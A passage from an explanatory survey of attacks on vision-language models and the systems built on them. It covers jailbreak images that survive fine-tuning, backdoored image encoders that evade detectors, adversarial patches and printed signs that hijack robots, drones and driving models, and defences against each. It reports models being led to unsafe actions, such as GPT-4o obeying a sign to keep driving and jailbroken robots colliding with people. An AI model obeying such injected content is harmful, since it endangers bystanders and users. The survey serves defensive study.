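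A second experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because it used the image alone. They had the same fully MIS-tuned 7B model continue 1,225 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Two automatic classifiers then checked the continuations for toxic language of any kind.

| Image | Flagged by Perspective | Flagged by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15.11% | 5.35% |
| Ordinary jailbreak image, no limit | 8.18% | 0.92% |
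| SEA image | 58.18% | 49.46% |

This is the paper's best evidence that something in the picture itself still has an effect after full safety training. The ordinary image even lowered the toxicity. However, the test suits the attack, because Wang and colleagues computed the image partly to make abusive text more likely. The test also measures offensive language, which is a different harm from detailed help with a crime.

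SEA doesn't limit how much the picture can be changed, so these results don't show that an attack image close to an ordinary photograph would work as well after fine-tuning. This matters mainly when the attacker has to get the picture past someone else, because an attacker who is also the user can upload anything.

The evidence also covers only one model family and two training sets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may train on millions of specialised examples, far more than OmniAlign-V contains.

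SEA images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. This limits the attack, but it strengthens the case that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base model. If the images had worked equally well on unrelated models, their success on fine-tuned Qwen2-VL might have reflected a weakness common to most VLMs. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) found a similar limit for images that steer the choices of web-browsing agents, which succeeded 4.5 to 23.8 per cent of the time across model families.

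### Evidence from other base models

No independent team seems to have repeated the SEA experiment on vision-language models. The closest parallel is a text-only study, *One Leak Away*, in which Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open language models on five ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic and programming. Jailbreak prompts made on a fine-tuned model's own base transferred to it significantly better than prompts made on unrelated bases. Fine-tuning may have weakened refusals in all the models, but that alone wouldn't explain why prompts from a model's own base worked better.

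Tan and colleagues then built a stronger attack that selects prompts by their effect on the base model's internal vectors. Its average success rate on the fine-tuned models ranged from 62.6 to 89.0 per cent, depending on the base model. Further training on human preferences reduced success by between 5 and 13 percentage points but never came close to stopping the attack. For all eight base models, the attack succeeded at least as often after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters as after ordinary fine-tuning.

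However, the stronger prompts often succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on models built on a different base model. Much of their success may therefore come from weaknesses that many language models share. A version of SEA adapted to text succeeded only 13.2 to 40.4 per cent of the time, little better than the standard attack that Tan and colleagues combined it with. They suggest the method carries over poorly because changing words is too different from making small changes to pixels, so this result is weak evidence of how reliable SEA is on images.

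*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports image attacks on a more heavily modified model, OpenVLA, a robot controller derived from a Prismatic VLM. The attacks placed a printed pattern in view to make the robot fail at its task. Without an attack, the robot completed 68.75 per cent of its tasks. Patterns made on the Prismatic ancestor lowered this to between 33.2 and 41.4 per cent, depending on the method.

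Patterns made on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same kind of language model as OpenVLA but a different encoder, did less damage, leaving the robot with about 44 to 45 per cent. Patterns made on PaliGemma, which shares neither component with OpenVLA, did little more than a random pattern. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the encoder matters more than the language model for attacks through images. But the attack only had to disrupt the robot's perception, so these figures don't show that jailbreaks survive in the same way.

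### Safety data that teaches more than refusing

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer with suitable data, although crude safety data creates problems of its own. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of safety data, including VLGuard, an earlier set of 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless examples in which the answer to an unsafe request is usually a short apology. Fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard cut FigStep's success rate from 38.8 per cent to zero.

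A harder test showed how it did so. MSSBench pairs the same harmless question with different pictures, some of which make the situation dangerous. "Is this a good place to climb?" would be fine with a photograph of a climbing wall but not with one of an electricity pylon. A model should help in the safe case and give a warning in the dangerous one. These are the results for Qwen2-VL 7B, with accuracy on a general test that uses several images at once in the last column:

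| Safety data | Safe situations handled correctly | Dangerous situations handled correctly | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.23% | 4.98% | 62.90% |
| Text only | 99.61% | 3.83% | 62.83% |
| VLGuard, short refusals | 64.37% | 62.07% | 45.79% |
| VLGuard, answers rewritten to give reasons | 91.19% | 22.99% | 61.75% |

The rise from 4.98 to 62.07 per cent is misleading because the model had mostly learned to refuse when it saw a picture. When Ding and colleagues paired the safe questions with a blank white image, it refused 42.15 per cent of them, compared with 17.62 per cent when there was no image. Rewriting the answers to explain the danger removed most of this excess caution and restored the general accuracy, but it also showed that the model rarely recognised a dangerous situation.

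Ding and colleagues created MIS to teach models to recognize harm that the relationship between two pictures reveals. Each test question combines two such pictures with a neutral sentence. For example, pictures of a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately, but a question about putting one inside the other may be about secret filming. The training answers describe both pictures and reason about the risk before responding. Ding and colleagues report that fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B on about 4,000 of these examples and 500 general ones greatly reduced attack success on several safety tests and slightly improved average accuracy on five general tests.

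MIS is also the training set that SEA overcame. Learning to reason about dangerous pictures evidently doesn't protect a model against a picture computed to bypass that reasoning. (A later section covers training an encoder directly on adversarial images.)

If fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety, the developer can train it again on safe answers. Gulati and Raval tried this with their biased version of Gemma3-4B, and it worked better than adjusting the model's internal vectors while it ran, though some harmful behaviour remained. Preventing the loss of safety may be easier than reversing it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as a form of forgetting and adapts methods that help networks keep old skills while they learn new ones. Its experiments use language models without vision, so they don't show whether the same methods would preserve refusals that depend on a picture.

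## Can a backdoor in a shared encoder reach the models built on it?

The attacks covered so far exploit weaknesses that training created by accident, while a backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants before the model's release. The attacker alters the model or its training data so that the model errs whenever a chosen trigger is in the picture, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes only the picture. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

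Suppose someone adds a backdoor to CLIP's public encoder and republishes it, claiming that the new version reads packaging better. The supermarket uses it in both its photo-sorting program and its chatbot, and other companies download it too. The attacker doesn't need to know who they are. A trader who knew the trigger could add it to a picture of a banned product, and all of these systems would mistake the product for biscuits.

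### BadVision

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this scenario on the version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 and on EVA, the encoder in MiniGPT-4. Their attack, BadVision, retrains a public encoder so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same vectors as one picture the attacker has chosen, while other pictures keep roughly their old vectors. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The attacker needs the encoder and 5,000 ordinary pictures, but no knowledge of the models that will use the encoder.

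In one test the chosen picture was the Mona Lisa, and LLaVA described a bus at a bus stop as a painting of a smiling woman in a museum. Liu and Zhang counted a caption as a success if it named the main subject of the chosen picture. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 and 98 to 99 per cent on MiniGPT-4. A pattern of the same strength computed for the unaltered encoders succeeded on 10 to 53 per cent of pictures with LLaVA, depending on the collection, and on at most 3 per cent with MiniGPT-4, so most of the effect comes from the change to the encoder.

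They then ran eight benchmarks. Three test captioning, two test question answering, and three are versions of POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, original encoder | Altered, no trigger | Altered, trigger | MiniGPT-4, original encoder | Altered, no trigger | Altered, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
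| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 4.4 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 6.0 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 27.0 |
| POPE, adversarial | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 59.6 |
| POPE, popular | 85.5 | 85.4 | 1.2 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 59.6 |
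| POPE, random | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 61.6 |

Without the trigger, LLaVA answered questions as well as before. Captioning scores fell by three to seven points across the two models. A developer might notice this drop, but only by comparing the altered encoder with the original. With the trigger, the captions were useless. LLaVA still scored about 35 on the two question sets, but mostly by luck. Over a third of those questions have yes-or-no answers, and it got 54 per cent of them right, compared with 14.73 per cent of the open questions. MiniGPT-4's question scores fell little, but they were already poor. Liu and Zhang put LLaVA's average loss at 77.6 per cent, although the scores in the table give about 86 per cent.

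Liu and Zhang ran only one detector, DECREE. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes an encoder give many different pictures nearly the same vectors, which requires the encoder's weights and a sample of pictures. Backdoored encoders tend to need only a small pattern, so DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern's relative size is below 0.1. It caught an older attack, BadEncoder, on both encoders. BadVision's CLIP encoder scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223, because it had been trained to pass this kind of test. A version without that training scored 0.051, so DECREE would have caught it. Liu and Zhang didn't run the best-known detectors for classifiers, which need a list of possible classes that a VLM's encoder doesn't have.

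### Whether later training removes it

The LLaVA recipe keeps the encoder frozen, so the backdoor stays in place. The projector and the language model could in principle learn to ignore its effect, but training on clean pictures gives no signal to do so, because those pictures don't contain the trigger and the vectors the trigger produces resemble those of an ordinary picture. Liu and Zhang put the altered encoder into the 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5, which has a different projector and language model from the 7-billion-weight version, and the ASR was again 100 per cent. They give no figure for a model trained on the altered encoder from the start, which would be the more direct test.

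They also retrained the altered CLIP encoder for three passes over 30,000 clean pictures, and the backdoor mostly survived. The table adds results for backdoors in the projector from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). In that paper, Yang, Zhou and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor in each model and then trained the projector on 1,000 clean examples.

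| Backdoored part, which the developer then retrains | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder (BadVision) | 100% | 93.8–94.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5's projector, six attacks, captioning | 81.6–100% | 28.3–98.4% |
| Qwen3-VL's projector, six attacks, captioning | 95.7–100% | 4.9–96.1% |

On LLaVA, five of the six backdoors kept an ASR above 83 per cent. On Qwen3-VL the results varied much more. In a question-answering test, the same training removed most of the backdoors but sometimes made the model much less accurate on clean pictures. In one case the ASR fell from 97.46 to 0.20 per cent, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83.56 to 8.66. Longer training may not help either. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a projector backdoor that kept an ASR above 80 per cent after 20 passes through clean data.

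Survival also depends on where the attacker puts the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted one in the parts of vision-language-action models that change little during fine-tuning. After users' fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor succeeded 95.3 and 91.7 per cent of the time in two simulators, and 79.8 per cent on real robots. An earlier attack that did not account for how much each part changes succeeded between 31.7 and 39.4 per cent of the time. As with jailbreak images that survive fine-tuning, the attacker benefits because the derived model stays close to its base. All of these tests used far less training than the Qwen team gave Qwen3-VL's encoder.

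### Catching the trigger when a picture arrives

A developer who can't tell whether an encoder has a backdoor can still check each incoming picture for a trigger. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by gradually covering the picture and tracking how the encoder's vectors change. While the trigger works, it dominates the vectors, so hiding other parts of the picture barely changes them. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, it stops working and the vectors change abruptly. A clean picture's vectors change more smoothly.

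The check has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into a grid of 16 × 16 squares and hide them one at a time in random order, keeping a copy of the picture at each stage. Discard the last quarter of the copies, because hiding most of a picture changes the vectors of clean pictures sharply too.
2. Run every copy through the encoder to get one vector for each.
3. Measure the average distance between the first five vectors, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Multiply it by a fixed factor, 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, to get a radius.
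4. Group together vectors that lie within this radius of one another. If they form more than one group, flag the picture.

Suppose the first five vectors of a triggered picture lie 0.001 apart on average, which gives a radius of 0.05. If the vector moves by 0.3 when the trigger fails, the sequence splits into two groups. For a clean picture, the first five might lie 0.008 apart, which gives a radius of 0.4, and no single step is large enough to split the sequence.

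Huang and colleagues made their own version of BadVision, with an aeroplane as the chosen subject, and it succeeded on 99 per cent of triggered pictures. This is independent evidence that the attack works. BackdoorIDS caught 97 of the 100 triggered pictures but also flagged 23.78 per cent of 1,900 clean ones. Two earlier detectors did much worse, with PatchProcessing catching 41 per cent of the triggered pictures and DeDe 7 per cent. DeDe also flagged 29.68 per cent of the clean pictures, so it was more likely to flag a clean picture than a triggered one. Against four other attacks, BackdoorIDS caught between 83 and 96 per cent of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 17 to 28 per cent of clean ones.

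The false alarms are a serious obstacle to using it. Even in this test, where one picture in 20 carried the trigger, fewer than one in five of the flagged pictures contained it. If one customer photograph in 10,000 carried a trigger, the supermarket's app would raise about 2,400 false alarms for each real one. Counting every flagged picture as a failure lowered the model's captioning score from 85.30 to 68.68. A coarser grid may be a better compromise. On BadCLIP, another attack on CLIP, an 8 × 8 grid cut false alarms from 25.76 to 6.67 per cent, while detection fell from 95.84 to 86.4 per cent.

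BackdoorIDS needs access to the encoder but not to its training data or any clean examples, so a developer who runs the model can use it. A developer who only calls a model through an interface can't use it unless the provider also returns the encoder's vectors. Huang and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would try to make the trigger's effect fade gradually as squares disappear, and DECREE's failure is a reason to take that seriously.

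### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Yang and colleagues try to repair the model instead. Their method, OrthoPurify, needs the suspect weights, the original weights from before the suspect fine-tuning, and a few clean examples (64 in the main tests). Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect weights and the original ones. OrthoPurify briefly fine-tunes the original weights on the clean examples to see how harmless training changes them, then compares the main directions of the two changes. In their experiments most directions lay within 30 degrees of each other, but backdoored models also had a few that lay more than 70 degrees from anything in the harmless change. OrthoPurify removes those beyond 50 degrees:

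W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

The columns of D are the suspicious directions, each of length 1. Suppose one row of ΔW is (3, 0.5) and the suspicious direction is (0, 1). The formula subtracts (0, 0.5), leaving (3, 0), which preserves what the model learned in the other direction.

This repair reduced the attack success rate to zero for all six projector backdoors, on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, in captioning and question answering. It cut BadVision's attack success rate from 96.88 to 6.84 per cent without lowering the captioning score. Repairing a model that has no backdoor is usually harmless, although one clean version of LLaVA dropped from 71.03 to 66.93 on VQAv2.

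Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence, but only with a simple patch trigger in LLaVA's projector. One attacker kept the backdoor's directions close to harmless ones, and the defence then failed at its default threshold of 50 degrees. In the settings where the backdoor worked before the repair, the ASR was still 91 to 96 per cent afterwards. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees reduced the ASR to zero. The defence therefore worked against this attacker only after the defender had adjusted it to the attack, and nobody knows how well it would work against a BadVision encoder built to evade it.

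OrthoPurify needs the model's original weights, which limits it more than its success rates suggest. If someone has tampered with OpenAI's CLIP, a developer who has OpenAI's version can use that instead. OrthoPurify helps when the altered model has also learned something worth keeping. It can't help if the first published version already contains the backdoor, because there is then no clean version to compare with. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair for CLIP-type models that doesn't require the original weights. It tries to reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tunes the model on a small amount of clean data.

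Developers can also introduce a backdoor unknowingly by fine-tuning on tampered data. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a defence called BYE, which uses the model's attention (how much weight it gives to each part of the input) to find suspicious examples and then retrains without them. This addresses a failure introduced during fine-tuning. If the backdoor came with the encoder and the fine-tuning data are clean, there are no tampered examples to remove.

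### Outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the planted backdoors described above for their own experiments. The closest thing to a public case is an accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web pictures, for poisoned examples. They found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They then recovered a pattern from a model published by the open-source project OpenCLIP. This pattern made the model match 98.92 per cent of unrelated test pictures to that caption.

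They conclude that the repeated pictures had created an unintended backdoor. The success rate alone doesn't prove this, since a search for a pattern that fools a model can succeed without any backdoor. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which looks for backdoors in text encoders, also found backdoor-like features in harmless models and had to add a step to tell them apart from planted ones.

A deliberate attack through web data would need few pictures. In experiments by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, tampering with 0.01 per cent of the training pairs gave one CLIP-type model a backdoor with a 100 per cent success rate in classification. It is less clear whether such a backdoor would also control the text a VLM generates. When Liu and Zhang tried two poisoning attacks of this kind on CLIP, the vectors of pictures containing the trigger moved only slightly towards that of the attacker's chosen picture.

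Whoever trains the encoder is in the best position to prevent this. Poisoned examples tend to lie apart from their neighbours in the model's vector space, and Huang and colleagues scored all of CC3M for such outliers in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the data and retraining cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1 per cent. A company that downloads a finished encoder usually can't do this because it has neither the training data nor the means to retrain the encoder.

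## What happens when such a model guides a vehicle, drone or robot?

Suppose the supermarket uses a vision-language model to control a warehouse robot. The robot may use the same encoder that sorts customers' photographs, with the same flaws. But the encoder's errors now affect how a metal arm moves near people, and may injure someone before anybody notices them.

An attacker who sends pictures to a chatbot controls every pixel, but one who wants to mislead a robot usually controls only an object in its view, such as a sticker or a sign, which has to work from angles and distances the attacker can't choose. However, the attacker may not have to overcome a refusal, because an answer like "go" is harmless in itself and becomes dangerous only in certain situations, such as when the light is red.

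### Changing the whole picture or adding a patch

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* uses that example to compare the two kinds of attack. Google's open model PaliGemma 2 received a photograph of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go. The attack was white-box, and the attacker could change only the picture.

The model scores each possible next word, and a word that leads another by d points is e^d times as likely. NVIDIA first changed pixels across the whole picture. After four rounds of changes, "stop" was still 3.7 times as likely as "go", but after 20 rounds "go" was about 3,400 times as likely as "stop". The same method also made the model answer "eject", an answer few developers of a traffic-light system would have planned for.

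NVIDIA then changed only a white square that represented a sticker. The resulting patch depended so heavily on its exact position and the lighting that NVIDIA thinks it unlikely to work as a physical sticker. Attackers can make patches more reliable by designing them to work across many positions and lighting conditions.

This flaw is in a base model. The demonstration did not involve a vehicle or a model derived from the base model, so it does not show whether an application would inherit the flaw.

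### Printed signs

A sign with words on it is less fragile, because the model only has to read it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs as a form of visual prompt injection. The attacker can query the target model and knows the developer's instructions to it, but not its weights. An automated search chooses wording and colours that should work across many views of a scene.

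They tried the signs on three applications. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a drone looks for a particular police car. The third uses the questions from DriveLM, a driving system that asks a VLM about the scene before choosing an action. They also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its way.

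The table gives the share of attempts in which the model made the attacker's chosen error. The pictures in the first three rows were not used to design the signs.

| Error | Kind of test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on the crowded roof | Simulated pictures | 0% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| Taking a civilian car for the police car | Simulated pictures | 0% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
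| Choosing a wrong driving action | Street photographs, sign added digitally | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Driving on, sign on the vehicle ahead | Printed sign, real camera | 4.28% | 87.76% | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Driving on, sign beside the route | Printed sign, real camera | 4.28% | 92.50% | 17.40% | 42.14% |

GPT-4o chose the wrong roof for the drone to land on 72.75 per cent of the time, and the wrong driving action 81.78 per cent of the time, on the pictures used to design the signs. The drone figure comes from the paper itself; The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1 per cent. Burbano and colleagues also simulated the landing in a closed loop, in which the drone's movements change what its camera sees next. The drone landed on the hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs with a sign, and always landed on the safer roof without one.

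GPT-4o's results leave little doubt that the signs worked. InternVL2.5's driving result is much weaker evidence, because the model chose the wrong action in a third of attempts even when there was no sign, and its rates of wrong actions with and without a sign both varied by about 15 points. A smaller weakness of the physical test is that the researchers removed the object carrying the sign for the runs without an attack, so they didn't compare the attack with a blank or harmless sign. The test's success rates also count dangerous commands, not crashes.

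GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it read the scene correctly. In one physical trial, it identified the vehicle ahead and mentioned the risk of a collision, then concluded from the sign that it was safe to keep driving. A better encoder would not fix this and might make the sign easier for the model to read.

For comparison, Burbano and colleagues used the weights of LLaVA-1.6 to compute a patch without words. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the picture made the model choose the wrong roof in 10 per cent of attempts. A patch covering 64 per cent raised this to 40 per cent, but nobody could hide a patch that size.

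Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's questions to unmodified GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, so the DriveLM results do not come from a model trained for driving. The tendency to trust a sign must come from the base model, the instructions around it, or both. The instructions probably contribute, because the search sometimes took its wording from them. The researchers could have separated the two causes by changing only the instructions. They left models tuned for driving to future work, so it is unknown whether such training would remove the weakness. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, and current models may behave differently.

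### How a language model's output becomes a movement

In these applications, the VLM outputs text, which other software converts into steering or flight commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the movement directly. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a widely studied example, made by fine-tuning the Prismatic VLM on robot data. The model takes a camera picture and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs a few numbers that control a robot arm's next movement. Three of the numbers set the direction of travel, and the others control the hand's rotation and the gripper.

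A language model produces tokens, not measurements, so OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, which leaves out extreme movements. The developers then replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with these bins. Taking the middle of bin k gives

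movement = lowest value + (k + ½) × (highest value − lowest value) ÷ 256

If sideways movements range from −4 to +4 centimetres, each bin is about 0.03 centimetres wide. Token 192 moves the arm about 2 centimetres to the right, and token 64 moves it the same distance to the left. Both tokens are words in the language model's vocabulary. If a disturbance in the picture makes the model output the wrong one, the arm moves the wrong way.

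OpenVLA is trained only to predict the right action tokens. None of the 256 tokens stands for a refusal, so whatever Prismatic had learned about declining requests has no obvious way to affect the arm's movements. The π0 family of VLAs instead uses a separate component that starts from random movements and refines them over several steps, a method called flow matching.

### Patches that make robots fail

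*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) began this line of research with patches that push OpenVLA's movements away from the correct ones. These attacks require all the model's weights, while the attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) requires only the encoder's. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents a patch made on one vision-language-action (VLA) model and meant to work on others. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) targets the model's ability to locate the robot's arm in the image, which it needs to control any robot arm. Its patch weakens the features of the real arm and makes the model treat the patch as an arm.

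Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, compared these attacks in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of household-style tasks. They computed the patches on one group and tested them on all four. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the groups.

| In the robot's view | OpenVLA completes | π0 completes |
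|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53–78% | 85–95% |
| Patch from Xu and colleagues | 0–1% | 65–95% |
| Patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 0% | 53–97% |
| Patch from *VLA-Hijack* | 0–7% | 8–40% |
| Picture of a second robot arm | 1–7% | 25–61% |

The last row suggests that ordinary images can cause failures too. A picture of another robot arm, with no adversarial changes to its pixels, was nearly as damaging to OpenVLA as the computed patches. Two arms side by side in a warehouse could cause a similar failure by accident, though the researchers didn't test that.

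One patch also disrupted a physical arm that had to pick up a toy duck and put it in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without the patch and in 5 of 20 with it. This was a single task, but it is evidence that such patches can still work when printed and seen through a real camera.

Other attacks need finer control of the image. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that tiny changes, chosen for their effect on the projector's output, make a model's performance in LIBERO nearly collapse. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) computed images that make a robot stop acting and ignore further instructions, with an average success rate of 76.2 per cent on three VLAs. The strong transfer they report means that one image works with many different instructions, not on many models.

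None of these results shows that VLAs inherit weaknesses from the models they are built on, because the attacks start from a VLA or its own encoder. Xu and colleagues write that VLAs "likely inherit" these weaknesses, but this is an assumption of their method, not a finding.

### How much comes from the base model?

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, introduced earlier for its attack on OpenVLA, creates its patches using only Prismatic, with no access to any robot model. The researchers tested the patches on OpenVLA and on UniVLA, a second robot model built on Prismatic. They also tested patches of random noise and plain grey, because covering part of the picture could by itself disturb a robot. Each patch covered 5 per cent of the picture.

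| Patch | OpenVLA completes | UniVLA completes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% |
| Method of Xu and colleagues, applied to Prismatic | 46.20% | 59.10% |
| Strongest new method, applied to Prismatic | 33.20% | 45.95% |

Random noise alone caused more than half of the drop in success in each column. The strongest patch lowered success by 16 points more than noise did on OpenVLA and 22 points more on UniVLA. This extra drop is good evidence that the weakness is inherited, because patches made on the unrelated PaliGemma harmed OpenVLA no more than noise did.

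The attacker doesn't need to know the robot's tasks. Patches computed on a separate collection of real robot pictures worked almost as well as patches computed on LIBERO's own pictures, reducing success rates to 32.90 per cent for OpenVLA and 46.85 per cent for UniVLA. The damage was greatest in tasks that require locating an object precisely. All the robot trials were simulated.

An attacker with access to a robot model apparently does far more damage than one without it. The method of Xu and colleagues left OpenVLA completing at most 1 per cent of tasks in the comparison by Wang, Xu and Li, but 46.20 per cent when the patch came from Prismatic. The two studies may have placed their patches differently, so the gap is only a rough guide. It could mean that training on robot data introduced new weaknesses, or that the weaknesses were already in Prismatic but can be fully exploited only by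 an attacker who traces their effect on the robot's movements.

π0.5, a robot model built on PaliGemma, inherited almost none of PaliGemma's vulnerability to adversarial patches. It completed 96.6 per cent of tasks without a patch, 94.6 per cent with random noise and between 92.2 and 94.1 per cent with patches made on PaliGemma. The researchers offer two explanations. Training π0.5 changed a large share of PaliGemma's weights, and flow matching may smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the arm.

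They didn't test the two separately, but the results for π0 count against relying on flow matching. π0 also uses flow matching, and the patch from *VLA-Hijack* still made it fail at 60 to 92 per cent of its tasks. That patch was made for π0, so flow matching evidently doesn't protect a model from an attacker who has its weights. Extensive retraining more likely explains why π0.5 resists patches made on its ancestor, which would fit the earlier finding that updating the encoder defeats ordinary jailbreak images.

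Patches also transfer between finished robot models, but the reasons are harder to identify. *VLA-Hijack* reports transfer among OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. Since OpenVLA and UniVLA both come from Prismatic, a shared flaw could explain the transfer between them, but so could every robot's need to locate its own arm. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), a patch made on a robot controller called FastWAM cut the success rate of another, LaWAM, from 99.00 to 36.75 per cent. Earlier methods left it between 56.00 and 88.50 per cent. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a common base from that of similar training.

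### Typed instructions

Some robots refuse harmful requests because a chat model plans their actions. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) compared a baseline of plain requests for harmful actions with RoboPAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting a request until the robot complies. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that RoboPAIR succeeded every time on three systems: the Dolphins driving model, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner and a robot dog that used GPT-3.5. The actions it induced included blocking emergency exits and colliding with people.

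RoboPAIR adds a check that the robot can carry out the resulting commands. This matters because a model can agree to a harmful request but then output nonsense, which may not move the robot at all. The refusals that the attack overcame came with the chat models, so it is plausible that the robots inherited the weakness from them. However, the reported success rates are for the complete systems and don't show whether the same requests would have succeeded on the chat models alone.

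The same survey describes a different kind of attack on VLAs such as OpenVLA, in which text added to an instruction could produce any movement in the model's range, with effects that often lasted for many steps. The method comes from jailbreaks of language models, but here it takes control of the arm instead of overcoming a refusal. This attack requires the model's weights, but *SABER* (2026) does not. It makes small, plausible edits to an instruction that cause robots to fail, take needlessly long or break safety constraints.

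Connecting a language model to a robot may also introduce failures. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), another survey, notes that rewording an instruction can make a robot fail, although language models handle rewording well when they only answer in text. If so, testing a robot's language model in conversation doesn't show how reliably the robot follows instructions.

### What a controller could stop

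A list of permitted commands would block "eject" in NVIDIA's traffic light example, but not "go". Limits on speed or reach would do little against a patch on OpenVLA, because each of the model's action tokens already stands for an ordinary movement, and the arm makes these movements in the wrong place.

A collision check should help more if it relies on a separate sensor, such as one that measures distance. It would probably have stopped the small car in the CHAI experiment, because the attack was meant to drive the car into a vehicle directly ahead. But it may not detect that a roof is unsuitable for landing, and it would not stop a drone from following the wrong car. In the closed-loop simulation, the flight software carried out the dangerous landing in 92 per cent of runs.

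Robots also have sensors in their joints, which a patch cannot fool. Wang, Xu and Li used these sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture and compared this with where the encoder's vectors place it. On the physical arm, this check detected the patch in all 20 trials. The system suppressed the suspicious part of the picture, and the arm completed 16 of the 20 tasks instead of 5. Patches computed to evade the check lost most of their effect. The method wouldn't detect an attack that doesn't change how the arm looks but disguises the object it is reaching for.

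It also wouldn't catch a misleading sign, because the sign doesn't change where the robot appears to be. Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle can't simply ignore written instructions, since road workers use signs to direct traffic, and can't check the identity of everyone who might hold one up.

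## What happens when it runs a software agent or reads medical images?

A software agent can spend money, delete files and send messages. Suppose a supermarket clerk asks an agent to find the cheapest nut-free biscuits on a wholesale website and order a hundred boxes. One supplier has altered the photograph in its listing for almond biscuits. The agent takes a screenshot that includes this photograph, and its vision-language model interprets the biscuits as nut-free. The model plans to buy them because they seem to fit the request. It then issues a tool call, in this case a click on "buy", which orders a hundred boxes of the wrong biscuits.

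As with the misleading label on a biscuit packet, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to help. An agent makes the attack more harmful because it acts with the clerk's password and budget, which the attacker doesn't have.

Harm occurs only when the model wrongly believes or obeys what it sees and the application lets it act without a check. The application inherits the first failure if the base model makes the same mistake outside it. The application introduces the second, because a base model has no password or budget until a developer gives it one.

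### Following an attack through an agent

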